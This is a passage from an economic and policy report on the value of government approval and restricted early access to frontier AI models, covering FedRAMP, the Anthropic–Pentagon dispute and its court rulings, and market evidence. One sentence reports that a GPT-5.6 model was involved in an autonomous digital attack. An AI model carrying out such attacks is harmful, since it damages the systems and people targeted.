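| With access | $11.7 million | $10.1 million |
| Without access | $9.7 million | $8.1 million |
| Profit above the old level | $1.7 million | $0.1 million |
| Loss avoided | $0.3 million | $1.9 million |

An approved company can win customers from its competitors when few of them have the model, because it can offer something the rest can't. When most of them have it, they all improve, and competition leads them to pass the benefit on to customers through better service or lower prices. A company that goes without the model then loses business to nearly all its competitors.

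In the second case, approval protects a company from losses, but the company can still end up worse off than before the model existed. Over the 18 months of the long-window example, a company approved along with most of its competitors earns $1.8 million more than its old profit but spends $5 million to apply, leaving it $3.2 million behind. Applying was still the right decision, because without access it would have lost $34.2 million.

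Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's general models, so none of the three can use them to stand out from the other two, but a large cloud provider without them might lose customers. Similarly, if every frontier model went through government review, passing would be an ordinary condition of doing business and wouldn't set a developer apart.

Strong demand for access is hard to interpret. The organizations that pressed Anthropic for a Glasswing invitation may have expected to get ahead, feared falling behind, or wanted to fix their software before hackers found the flaws.

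### When the advantage disappears

Approved companies gain little from a short period of early access. The two-week GPT-5.6 preview was hardly long enough for most companies to change how they work or sign a major contract, so L was probably small too. A series of short previews could still give companies a larger advantage if the same ones got into every preview.

Close substitutes reduce g and can end the advantage before the model's general release. Stigler gave the example of bus companies, which would gain little from rules on their own industry because passengers can share private cars. Similarly, a company shut out of one AI model can use another, so the approved company's lead depends on how much better its model is. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese models as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to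 the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that open models match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models. It also found that Kimi K3 offered no clear saving once speed and the amount of text it used were taken into account. But even an equally expensive substitute greatly helps a company that can't buy the restricted model.

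Besanson is more pessimistic about substitutes. In his economic model, the gain from restricting an AI model lasts as long as the developer withholds it, and competition among weaker AI models doesn't erode it. But he acknowledges that assuming a single developer is a simplification. OpenAI reportedly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, so a real developer can't count on keeping its lead until it chooses to release its model.

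Governments can also restrict substitutes for an approved product. Around 1930, railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and states were setting weight limits on trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railroad station but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Western governments have debated restricting Chinese AI models for reasons such as privacy and cybersecurity. Whatever the merits of those reasons, a ban would make an approved American model more valuable to the companies that have it.

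Easy switching between models also weakens the advantage. Many companies now put a layer of software between their products and the AI, which lets them change models without rebuilding the products. An excluded company with this software can use a substitute while access is restricted, then switch to the restricted model on the day of its general release. Besanson expects easy switching to reduce a developer's incentive to discriminate, except where a product depends on one model's particular features. Switching helps an excluded company much less if its customers have already signed three-year contracts with an approved competitor.

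In Besanson's economic model, approved companies gain more when the program excludes a larger share of paying customers and when the restricted AI model is further ahead of the best public one. They gain nothing if every customer is admitted or the public model is just as capable. He estimates that Glasswing excluded about 95% of paying customers at its launch, but the true figure must have been higher, since Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and admitted only about 50 organizations. He also notes that a closed program can benefit society if the AI model is dangerous enough, even when its members profit.

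Admitting more companies doesn't help the ones that are still waiting. If a program grows from 20 security vendors to 200, the original 20 lose their lead over the 180 new members, but a small vendor still outside the program now has 200 better-equipped competitors instead of 20.

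## How do security authorizations shape the government market?

Companies needed official approval to sell cloud software to US agencies long before anyone restricted access to a frontier model. That approval depends on security authorizations, which are formal findings that a product or company meets government security rules and that agencies may use it. A civilian program called FedRAMP covers unclassified data, the Pentagon adds its own levels for military data, and companies that handle classified information also need a facility clearance.

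The two-week GPT-5.6 preview gave approved companies at most a short lead. A security authorization can give a much longer one, because competitors usually can't sell a cloud service to an agency until they finish the same process, which has often taken more than a year.

### How FedRAMP works

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program lets agencies share security reviews, so a cloud company doesn't have to repeat the whole review for each agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the program. The traditional route to authorization has four steps.

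1. Application: the company documents how its service protects data and finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it.
2. Assessment: an independent assessor tests the service against a long list of federal security controls. More sensitive data requires more controls.
3. Authorization: an official at the sponsoring agency accepts the remaining risk and signs an "authorization to operate." FedRAMP reviews the file and lists the service in its public marketplace. Other agencies can rely on the same file, although each still makes its own decision.
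4. Monitoring: the company keeps scanning for flaws, reports what it finds, and brings the assessor back every year.

Newcomers had trouble finding a sponsor because an agency had to spend staff time on a product it could not yet use, and a startup with no federal customers had few contacts to ask. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports that companies often spent years preparing documents, securing a sponsor and waiting for review. Sponsors could also drop out, and in January FedRAMP (2026) proposed a temporary route for companies that had unexpectedly lost theirs the year before.

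FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "a program operating in crisis" in late 2024. Approvals took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In fiscal 2025, FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations, up from an average of fewer than 50 a year, and cleared its backlog. GSA (2025) put the new approval time at about five weeks, but that probably excludes the months a company spends preparing. The total has since reached 500, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*.

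### What FedRAMP 20x changed

FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, is a new path to authorization that doesn't require a sponsor. Companies used to describe their security in writing, but 20x requires them to meet "Key Security Indicators," measurable results that software can often check. For example, a company might supply a current count of accounts protected by multi-factor authentication instead of writing that its employees log in securely.

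Some AI companies got an early start. According to FedRAMP's recap, the second pilot, for moderately sensitive data, was open only to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services on a priority list, and a few critical tools. FedRAMP had added ChatGPT to the priority list in September 2025. The pilot drew 14 qualifying submissions, and the first approvals came on March 6, 2026. Most other cloud startups that had missed the first pilot had to wait.

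The wait ended in stages. FedRAMP announced in June that 20x was widely available (*Propelling Change*, 2026), and applications for the two middle classes opened on August 31, according to the assessment firm Schellman (2026). By then, FedRAMP had renamed its levels and added an entry-level class. The counts below are from Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026).

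| Class | Closest old level | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 |
| B | Low | 12, all from the pilots |
| C | Moderate | 1 full certification and about 14 from the pilots |
| D | High | None |

Perplexity, an AI search company, holds the only full Class C certification. Nearly 100 other products have entered the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. For the most sensitive unclassified data, companies still need the older route, because FedRAMP did not publish draft requirements for a Class D pilot until October.

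Companies must keep meeting security requirements after they are certified. From January 1, 2027, they must include every Key Security Indicator in an annual independent assessment, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). FedRAMP also sends test messages to companies' security inboxes to check that someone responds.

Reliable cost figures are hard to find. In January 2026, FedRAMP asked for public comments on a proposal for reporting assessment costs. Dropping the sponsor requirement should save a newcomer time and travel to Washington, but it must still pay for engineers and an independent assessor.

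### Impact levels and facility clearances

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into impact levels according to the information they can hold.

| Impact level | Information |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled technical data |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
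| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Top Secret systems need separate approval. The levels build on FedRAMP, so a company that has passed a FedRAMP review can reuse much of that work.

Unlike an impact level, which applies to a service, a facility clearance applies to the company itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company and show that the work requires access to classified information. Investigators then examine the company's owners, senior managers and security practices. Employees who will see classified information also need personal clearances. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

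Foreign ownership can block a company's security clearance. Federal rules treat a company as under foreign influence if a foreign investor has the power to direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information, even if the investor never uses that power. The company must deal with that risk before it can get a clearance, and a board resolution may be enough if the foreign stake is small. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens with clearances. The rule favors American developers in classified work, but it also limits how much control they can sell to foreign investors.

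### Selling through an authorized host

A developer can give its model to a host that already has an authorized system, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's government cloud, instead of building its own. The host runs the model behind its own security controls, and the agency buys access from the host or from a contractor that has built a product on top. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defense contracts, offers a similar service called FedStart that runs other companies' software inside Palantir's authorized environment. Anthropic joined it in 2025.

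Running on a host that already has a security authorization can save a developer a year or more, because the authorization covers the host's data centers and networks and much of the paperwork is done. The developer still has to show that its own software is secure.

The developer also gives up control. Military and intelligence users have had Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic can't see what these users type, or change a model or shut it down once a partner has installed it. Cloud hosts and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, so government users may get a model later than commercial customers.

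Besides taking its usual cut, the host keeps the customer if the model changes. One of Anthropic's partners had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with the company and used Claude in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the partner switched that work to a competing model and kept its government contract, while Anthropic lost its place in it. A host that offers several models can therefore be in a safer position than any of their developers. The host's gain resembles the reseller's profit that Krueger found among importers, except that the host also does real security work.

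### Which frontier models agencies can use

By late 2026 the three leading American developers had all reached the federal market, but at different levels.

| Developer | Civilian agencies | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT has a 20x pilot certification at Class C | Agreement announced in February 2026 covers classified networks |
| Google | Gemini for Government has a 20x pilot certification at Class B | Available at Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, since December 2025 |
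| Anthropic | Claude received approval at the old High level in June 2025, and a 20x application is under way | Claude received approval at Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, but the Pentagon has since excluded it |

FedRAMP certifies services rather than models, so the listing for ChatGPT doesn't show which model an agency's staff are using. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise on August 4. That was less than four weeks after their public release, so an authorized service can bring agencies new models quickly.

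Kelley also noted that one of these models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks earlier. A FedRAMP certification would not settle whether such a model is safe to use, because the program examines how well a service protects the government's data, not what the model might do with hacking tools.

### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, approvals for sensitive data and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million when their relationship broke down over what the military could do with Claude.

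In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, so they existed only in the contract.

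Officials objected to a private company having any veto over lawful military operations. According to a court declaration by Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic suggested in December that Pentagon officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably object to depending on that call. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

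On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth soon announced that he was labeling the company a supply chain risk.

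OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth had told Anthropic that no other vendor had ever raised the same concerns. In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the protections OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater." The Pentagon could have chosen OpenAI without punishing Anthropic, since neither side disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its supplier.

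The formal designation followed on March 3. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) calls it the first applied to an American company. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract talks: "I think we are very close here."

### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One is a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

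In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She also found that the procurement law did not fit the facts. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a military system, but Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. According to her order, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

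The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The 2018 law covers someone who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave these words their neutral dictionary meanings, so a company's conduct could make it a risk even without a bad motive.

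Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk once it is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The difference in wording explains part of the split. The 2018 law does not require an "adversary," and the government told the D.C. Circuit in September that Lin's ruling concerned a separate action, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution on largely the same facts. Katsas found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, and he deferred much more than Lin did to the government's judgment on national security.

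Lin's reasoning is stronger on sabotage, because the government produced almost no evidence that Anthropic could tamper with Claude. The majority's reading avoids that problem because it doesn't require sabotage. The best justification for that reading is that when a model is already part of military systems, even an openly stated limit could cause trouble in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic had stated its limits in advance and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so a ban designed for saboteurs seems excessive for a disagreement over contract terms.

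Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

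### What the designation stops contractors from doing

Hegseth's February announcement went much further than either law. It barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, the ban would have forced Amazon to choose between keeping its Pentagon contracts and selling Claude, even to civilian customers. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

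| Contractor's activity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Putting Claude into a Pentagon information system | Barred |
| Hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor on such a system | Barred |
| Using Claude as a tool on a defense contract | Probably barred in most cases, but instructions differ |
| Using Claude for commercial customers or civilian agencies | Allowed, according to government lawyers |

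The hardest case is a contractor that uses Claude as a tool but doesn't deliver it to the Pentagon. Government lawyers told the California court that the procurement-law designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal summary. That assurance did not cover the other designation, which survived and which *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes as the broader of the two. The Pentagon's chief information officer had also told its offices in March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future defense contracts.

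In July agencies began asking contractors to find Claude in their systems, remove it, and certify that they no longer used it. Mayer Brown reports that the wording differed between agencies and even between offices of the same agency, so a contractor with several defense customers might have to sign several different certifications. The simplest way to be safe is to stop using Claude altogether, even where the law allows it, because a false certification can bring heavy penalties.

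Companies outside defense also became cautious. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic predicted in a lawsuit that it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue if the full set of restrictions returned, but those restrictions were much wider than the ban now in force.

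### Security and small suppliers

A government has good reasons to check suppliers before they handle its data, however good their products are. One cloud service may hold records for dozens of agencies, and attackers can use a small company with weak security to reach a larger target. A facility clearance also protects against owners who answer to a foreign government.

But approval is an imperfect measure of security. In *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, a ProPublica investigation, Dudley and Burke (2026) report that federal reviewers complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for one of Microsoft's largest cloud products. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers, yet FedRAMP approved the product. One case can't show that the whole program fails, and the measurable indicators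 in 20x may make such gaps harder to hide. Still, a startup with the same gaps and no powerful customers would probably have found it harder to get approved.

The best numbers on small suppliers come from a related Pentagon program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which covers contractors' own computer systems. GovBrief's *120-Minute Online Briefing* reports that about 73% of companies in the defense supply base are small businesses and that roughly 80,000 companies will need to reach the program's second level. Only 270 organizations held final certificates in late August 2025. Contracting officers were due to start requiring outside assessments for the second level on November 10, 2026.

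Those figures suggest a serious bottleneck, but they don't show that small companies have left the market. The count is more than a year old and predates the rule that made certification binding, so many companies may have been waiting. GovBrief also sells training on these requirements and benefits if they look daunting.

FedRAMP 20x has probably made entry easier for smaller cloud companies. Filevine, which makes legal software, received a Class C pilot certification alongside OpenAI. But Filevine and Perplexity are both well-funded, so their success is weak evidence of how a startup with ten employees would fare. New requirements could also make entry more expensive. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that GSA was considering privacy and security standards for AI vendors whose models process government information.

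A small supplier can read FedRAMP's published rules and estimate the cost of meeting them, but it can't plan for a designation like Anthropic's in the same way. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives those companies more reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposes.

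## How much is approval worth?

The best way to estimate what approval is worth would be an event study, which compares a company's share price just after some news with the price that ordinary market movements would predict. Researchers treat the difference as investors' estimate of what the news is worth. They could compare Anthropic's publicly traded Project Glasswing partners with similar companies it did not choose, in the days around April 7, 2026. No proper study of this kind seems to exist for any of the year's decisions.

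The later events would be harder to study. The June 12 order reached Anthropic after the stock market had closed on a Friday, so share prices could not respond until Monday, after a weekend of other news. OpenAI kept the names of its GPT-5.6 partners secret, so researchers cannot sort companies into approved and unapproved groups. The July report about Gold Eagle concerned a plan that the White House denied. The remaining evidence consists of daily price moves, data on business spending, and Anthropic's warnings to investors. Studies of other markets, where economists have measured something similar, help to supplement this evidence.

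### Security stocks after the April announcement

Shares of two Glasswing launch partners rose on the day Anthropic announced the program. CrowdStrike gained 6.2%, its best day in more than six months, and Palo Alto Networks gained nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* noted that Anthropic's announcements usually made cybersecurity stocks fall.

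These gains may overstate the value of being a partner, because other news arrived at about the same time. JPMorgan named Palo Alto its top pick in cybersecurity, and Inshorts' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto jump on Anthropic AI partnership* (2026) linked the stocks' overnight gains to a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, which could have lifted most shares.

The gains also followed a similar drop. In late March, when Fortune first reported that Mythos existed, CrowdStrike fell 7% in one session and Palo Alto 6%. A share that loses 7% and then gains 6.2% is still about 1% below where it started. Investors may have decided in April that the two companies would use the new model rather than lose business to it. If so, the partnership was valuable mainly as protection against a loss.

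Any such relief was brief. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, tracked the 13 largest listed cybersecurity companies, including these two. Their combined share price was already down 19.8% for the year at the end of March, and was down as much as 25.6% in April. By November 2 it was up 64.4% for the year, compared with 10.0% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

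CrowdStrike and Palo Alto supplied 47.4 percentage points of that gain, but this may partly reflect their high share prices rather than the value of early access. Privette's basket starts with the same number of shares in each company, so a $400 stock counts four times as much as a $100 one. Partner status also doesn't explain the timing well. If it had driven the gains, they should have started when Anthropic announced the partners, but the whole group sold off in mid-April.

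Privette's explanation is that investors had misjudged how AI would affect the industry. Finding a flaw is easier than fixing it, since a company must still approve the fix, install it and check that it works. AI models were finding more flaws and writing more software that needed protection, so demand for security products grew. That demand would help vendors whether or not they had early access to Mythos.

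CrowdStrike also disappointed investors despite its early access. Its shares fell 7% on June 4 after its quarterly forecasts missed high expectations, even though Mythos had increased demand for security software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026).

There isn't even a rough estimate for banks and cloud companies. JPMorganChase, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, but they earn so much from other business that normal daily share price changes would probably hide the effect of access to one restricted model.

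### What customers did during the shutdown

The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers after June 12. They should have left if access to the best model were extremely valuable.

The clearest sign of switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated weekly market shares from OpenRouter's traffic data. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

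That comparison exaggerates the damage, because the launch had temporarily raised Anthropic's share. Its share was 19.1% in the week before the launch, so the net fall was only 1.5 points. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew by about a third during June, so Anthropic, even with its best model switched off, was handling roughly a fifth more traffic at the end of the month than before Fable 5 launched.

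GLM's rise has another explanation. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the shutdown, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so many developers would have tried it anyway. GLM also didn't start from zero, since the same analysis shows an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic.

Card payments show bigger swings. Slash, a financial company with many startup customers, reported that OpenAI's share of AI spending rose by about 31 percentage points in the 30 days to June 24, compared with the previous three months (Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026)). But only 12 of those 30 days came after the shutdown. Anthropic's share then rebounded from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, according to Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026). This pattern would fit customers leaving during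 the shutdown and coming back afterward, but a few large bills could also produce it in a small sample, and Slash itself called the market noisy.

Ramp, a corporate card company with more than 70,000 business customers, found no mass departure from Anthropic. In June, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share was almost flat at 39.5% (Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026)). Ramp counts whether a business pays a developer at all, so it would miss a company that kept its Claude subscription but moved some work elsewhere for two weeks. Many companies could do this easily, because 52% of businesses using either Anthropic or OpenAI now use both (Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026)).

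In the month after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for extra performance. He expected actual use of Fable 5 to be even lower because the sample leaned toward technology companies.

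If most businesses that could buy the best model chose a cheaper one, being shut out of it probably did them little harm. But the shutdown may partly explain the low uptake. Fable 5 came back with a filter that passed some ordinary coding requests to an older model, and *Quantitative Analysis* describes a weekly cap on its use. Businesses in July were therefore judging a less useful product than the one Anthropic had launched in June.

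These numbers also allow a rough guess at Anthropic's lost sales. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, which is about $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable 5 would have earned 11.4% of that, as it later did among Ramp's customers, the shutdown affected about $260 million of sales. The actual loss was probably smaller, since many customers would have used Anthropic's older models instead.

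### How investors saw the shutdown

Anthropic was a private company in June, so it had no public share price. Traders could bet on its value through a contract tied to its expected public offering, and that contract fell 3.7% after the shutdown (Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*). For a company worth $1 trillion, a 3.7% fall would be $37 billion, more than a hundred times the sales at stake. A fall that large could be reasonable if investors expected more shutdowns. But outstanding bets on the contract totaled only $8.6 million, so a few traders could have moved the price.

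The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to isolate the order's effect by updating its model of Anthropic's finances. In its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the median forecast of Anthropic's market value 90 days after its public offering rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, for reasons unrelated to the order. But the low end of the forecast range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of an offering by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After Commerce lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion.

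This is one forecaster's judgment, not a measurement, but the pattern makes sense. A temporary order has little effect on a company's expected value if investors think it will end soon. But the order makes it easier to imagine an extreme outcome in which the government keeps the company's best products off the market for years.

Anthropic described that risk in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public. It disclosed the June shutdown and warned that the government could take similar actions again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said the Pentagon dispute might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that customers might delay or cancel purchases,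 or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic told investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warned that new rules could stop it from serving customers with links to China (Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*).

A prospectus is weak evidence of how large a risk is. Companies list everything that might go wrong because investors can sue over a risk the company didn't disclose, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. The warning about customers has some outside support. After the shutdown, the research firm Gartner told its business clients that "unpredictable government interventions" were now an operational risk, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used the episode to argue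 against relying on a single option (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Foreign customers may pay less for an American model because the US government can turn it off, even if it is approved today.

### What Anthropic's valuation shows

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on November 19, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Pentagon was still excluding the company as a supply chain risk. By mid-June, the Pentagon claimed it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

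Anthropic's case suggests that a developer can succeed without government approval. Its revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, even though the shutdown and the dispute both overlapped with those months. The main reason is that Anthropic had enough commercial business to survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million in total, less than half a percent of what Anthropic was earning per year by May.

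The valuation doesn't show that approval is worthless. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth without the dispute. If the dispute had lowered the price by 5%, shareholders would have lost almost $90 billion, and the public offering would still have been the largest on record. The share price also moved far more than 5% within weeks, so no one can identify a modest discount for political risk in it. The shares fell below the offering price of $83 in the first week, as Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and by December 4 they were about 45% above it.

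A bigger problem is that by November Anthropic had the approval that mattered most. Commerce had lifted its controls in June, and ordinary customers could buy Fable 5.2. The $1.75 trillion is therefore the value of a developer that had lost the military market but could sell freely almost everywhere else. It is weak evidence of what the company would have been worth if the June order had stayed in force.

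The slower growth in the third quarter is equally hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called 45% growth disappointing by the company's standards and blamed unpopular models, Fable's rules on data retention and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. These factors could explain the slowdown without government gating.

Anthropic's size also makes it a poor guide for other firms. A startup that sold only to defense contractors could have gone out of business in the same dispute. And because the valuation is of a developer, it can't show how much an approved bank or software company gained over a competitor. Better evidence of that comes from markets where approval has a price or where researchers could compare firms with and without it.

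### The price of a faster drug review

American drug companies can buy a faster decision from the government. In 2007 Congress created the priority review voucher, which the Food and Drug Administration gives to companies that develop treatments for certain neglected diseases. Congress later added rare childhood diseases and some public health threats. The holder can use the voucher on any other drug, and the agency then aims to decide in about six months instead of ten. Companies can sell their vouchers, so roughly four months of earlier entry has a market price.

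The first voucher sale, in 2014, was for $67.5 million, and a year later AbbVie paid a record $350 million for one. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Drug Development* (2020), counted 31 vouchers awarded between 2009 and 2019, of which companies had sold 17. As supply grew, the usual price settled at around $100 million. It rose to about $150 million in late 2024, as Congress let the program for rare childhood diseases lapse. These prices come to between $17 million and $88 million for each month saved.

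Ridley and Régnier (2016), in *The Commercial Market for Priority Review Vouchers*, explained that a voucher is valuable because the company using it starts selling sooner, has more months of sales before its patents expire, and may reach doctors before a competitor does. They also expected the price to fall as more vouchers reached the market, because the companies with the most to gain would buy first.

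Vouchers are the closest match to early access to an AI model. Both give a company a few extra months without improving the product itself. A voucher's price combines the monthly gain and the length of the window from the earlier formula for the value of approval.

But voucher prices overstate what a typical approved company would gain from AI access. The buyer is whichever drug company expects to profit most from the four months a voucher saves, often one with a drug that could sell for billions. AI developers choose their partners for other reasons, and a partner can't sell its place to a company that would use it better. Patents also protect a drug after launch, while an approved company's lead starts to disappear once everyone can buy the model.

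The first voucher sold shows how little a short lead can be worth. Sanofi and Regeneron bought it to speed up approval of Praluent, a cholesterol drug competing with a similar one from Amgen called Repatha. Amgen had applied first, but the voucher got Praluent approved in July 2015, about a month before Repatha. Repatha still went on to outsell Praluent.

### The value of political connections

Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) studied Indonesia under President Suharto, who had ruled for about three decades and whose family and allies controlled many large businesses. Fisman used rumors about Suharto's health to separate the value of connections from everything else that made these companies profitable. If a company was worth more because of its ties to the president, its shares should fall further than other companies' shares when investors thought he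 might die.

A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated business groups from 1 to 5 on their dependence on Suharto. Fisman compared the share prices of 79 listed companies during six episodes of bad news about Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997. The more dependent companies' shares fell more each time. He then asked investment bankers how far the whole market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and they suggested about 20%. From this figure and the share price falls, Fisman estimated that connections made up about 23% of the value of the best-connected companies.

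The estimate depends on that guess and assumes that share prices would respond to Suharto's death in the same proportions as to a rumor. It also covers everything his friends received, including import licenses, monopolies and loans. Permission to use one AI model is a much smaller favor, and Indonesian companies could not get most of what the president controlled anywhere else.

Later research on the United States produced very different answers. In *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (2012), Fisman and four colleagues used the same approach with news of Dick Cheney's heart attacks and the odds of a Republican victory in 2000. They found that ties to him had no value that investors could detect, and credited American institutions with limiting favors to connected companies.

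But *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu et al., 2016) found a large effect during the financial crisis. In November 2008, news broke that Timothy Geithner would become Treasury secretary. The stocks of financial firms with ties to him gained about 6% more than expected after one full trading day and about 12% after ten. They lost some of that gain when a tax problem threatened his confirmation. One explanation is that investors expected officials to make many urgent decisions with few fixed rules, and to rely on people they knew.

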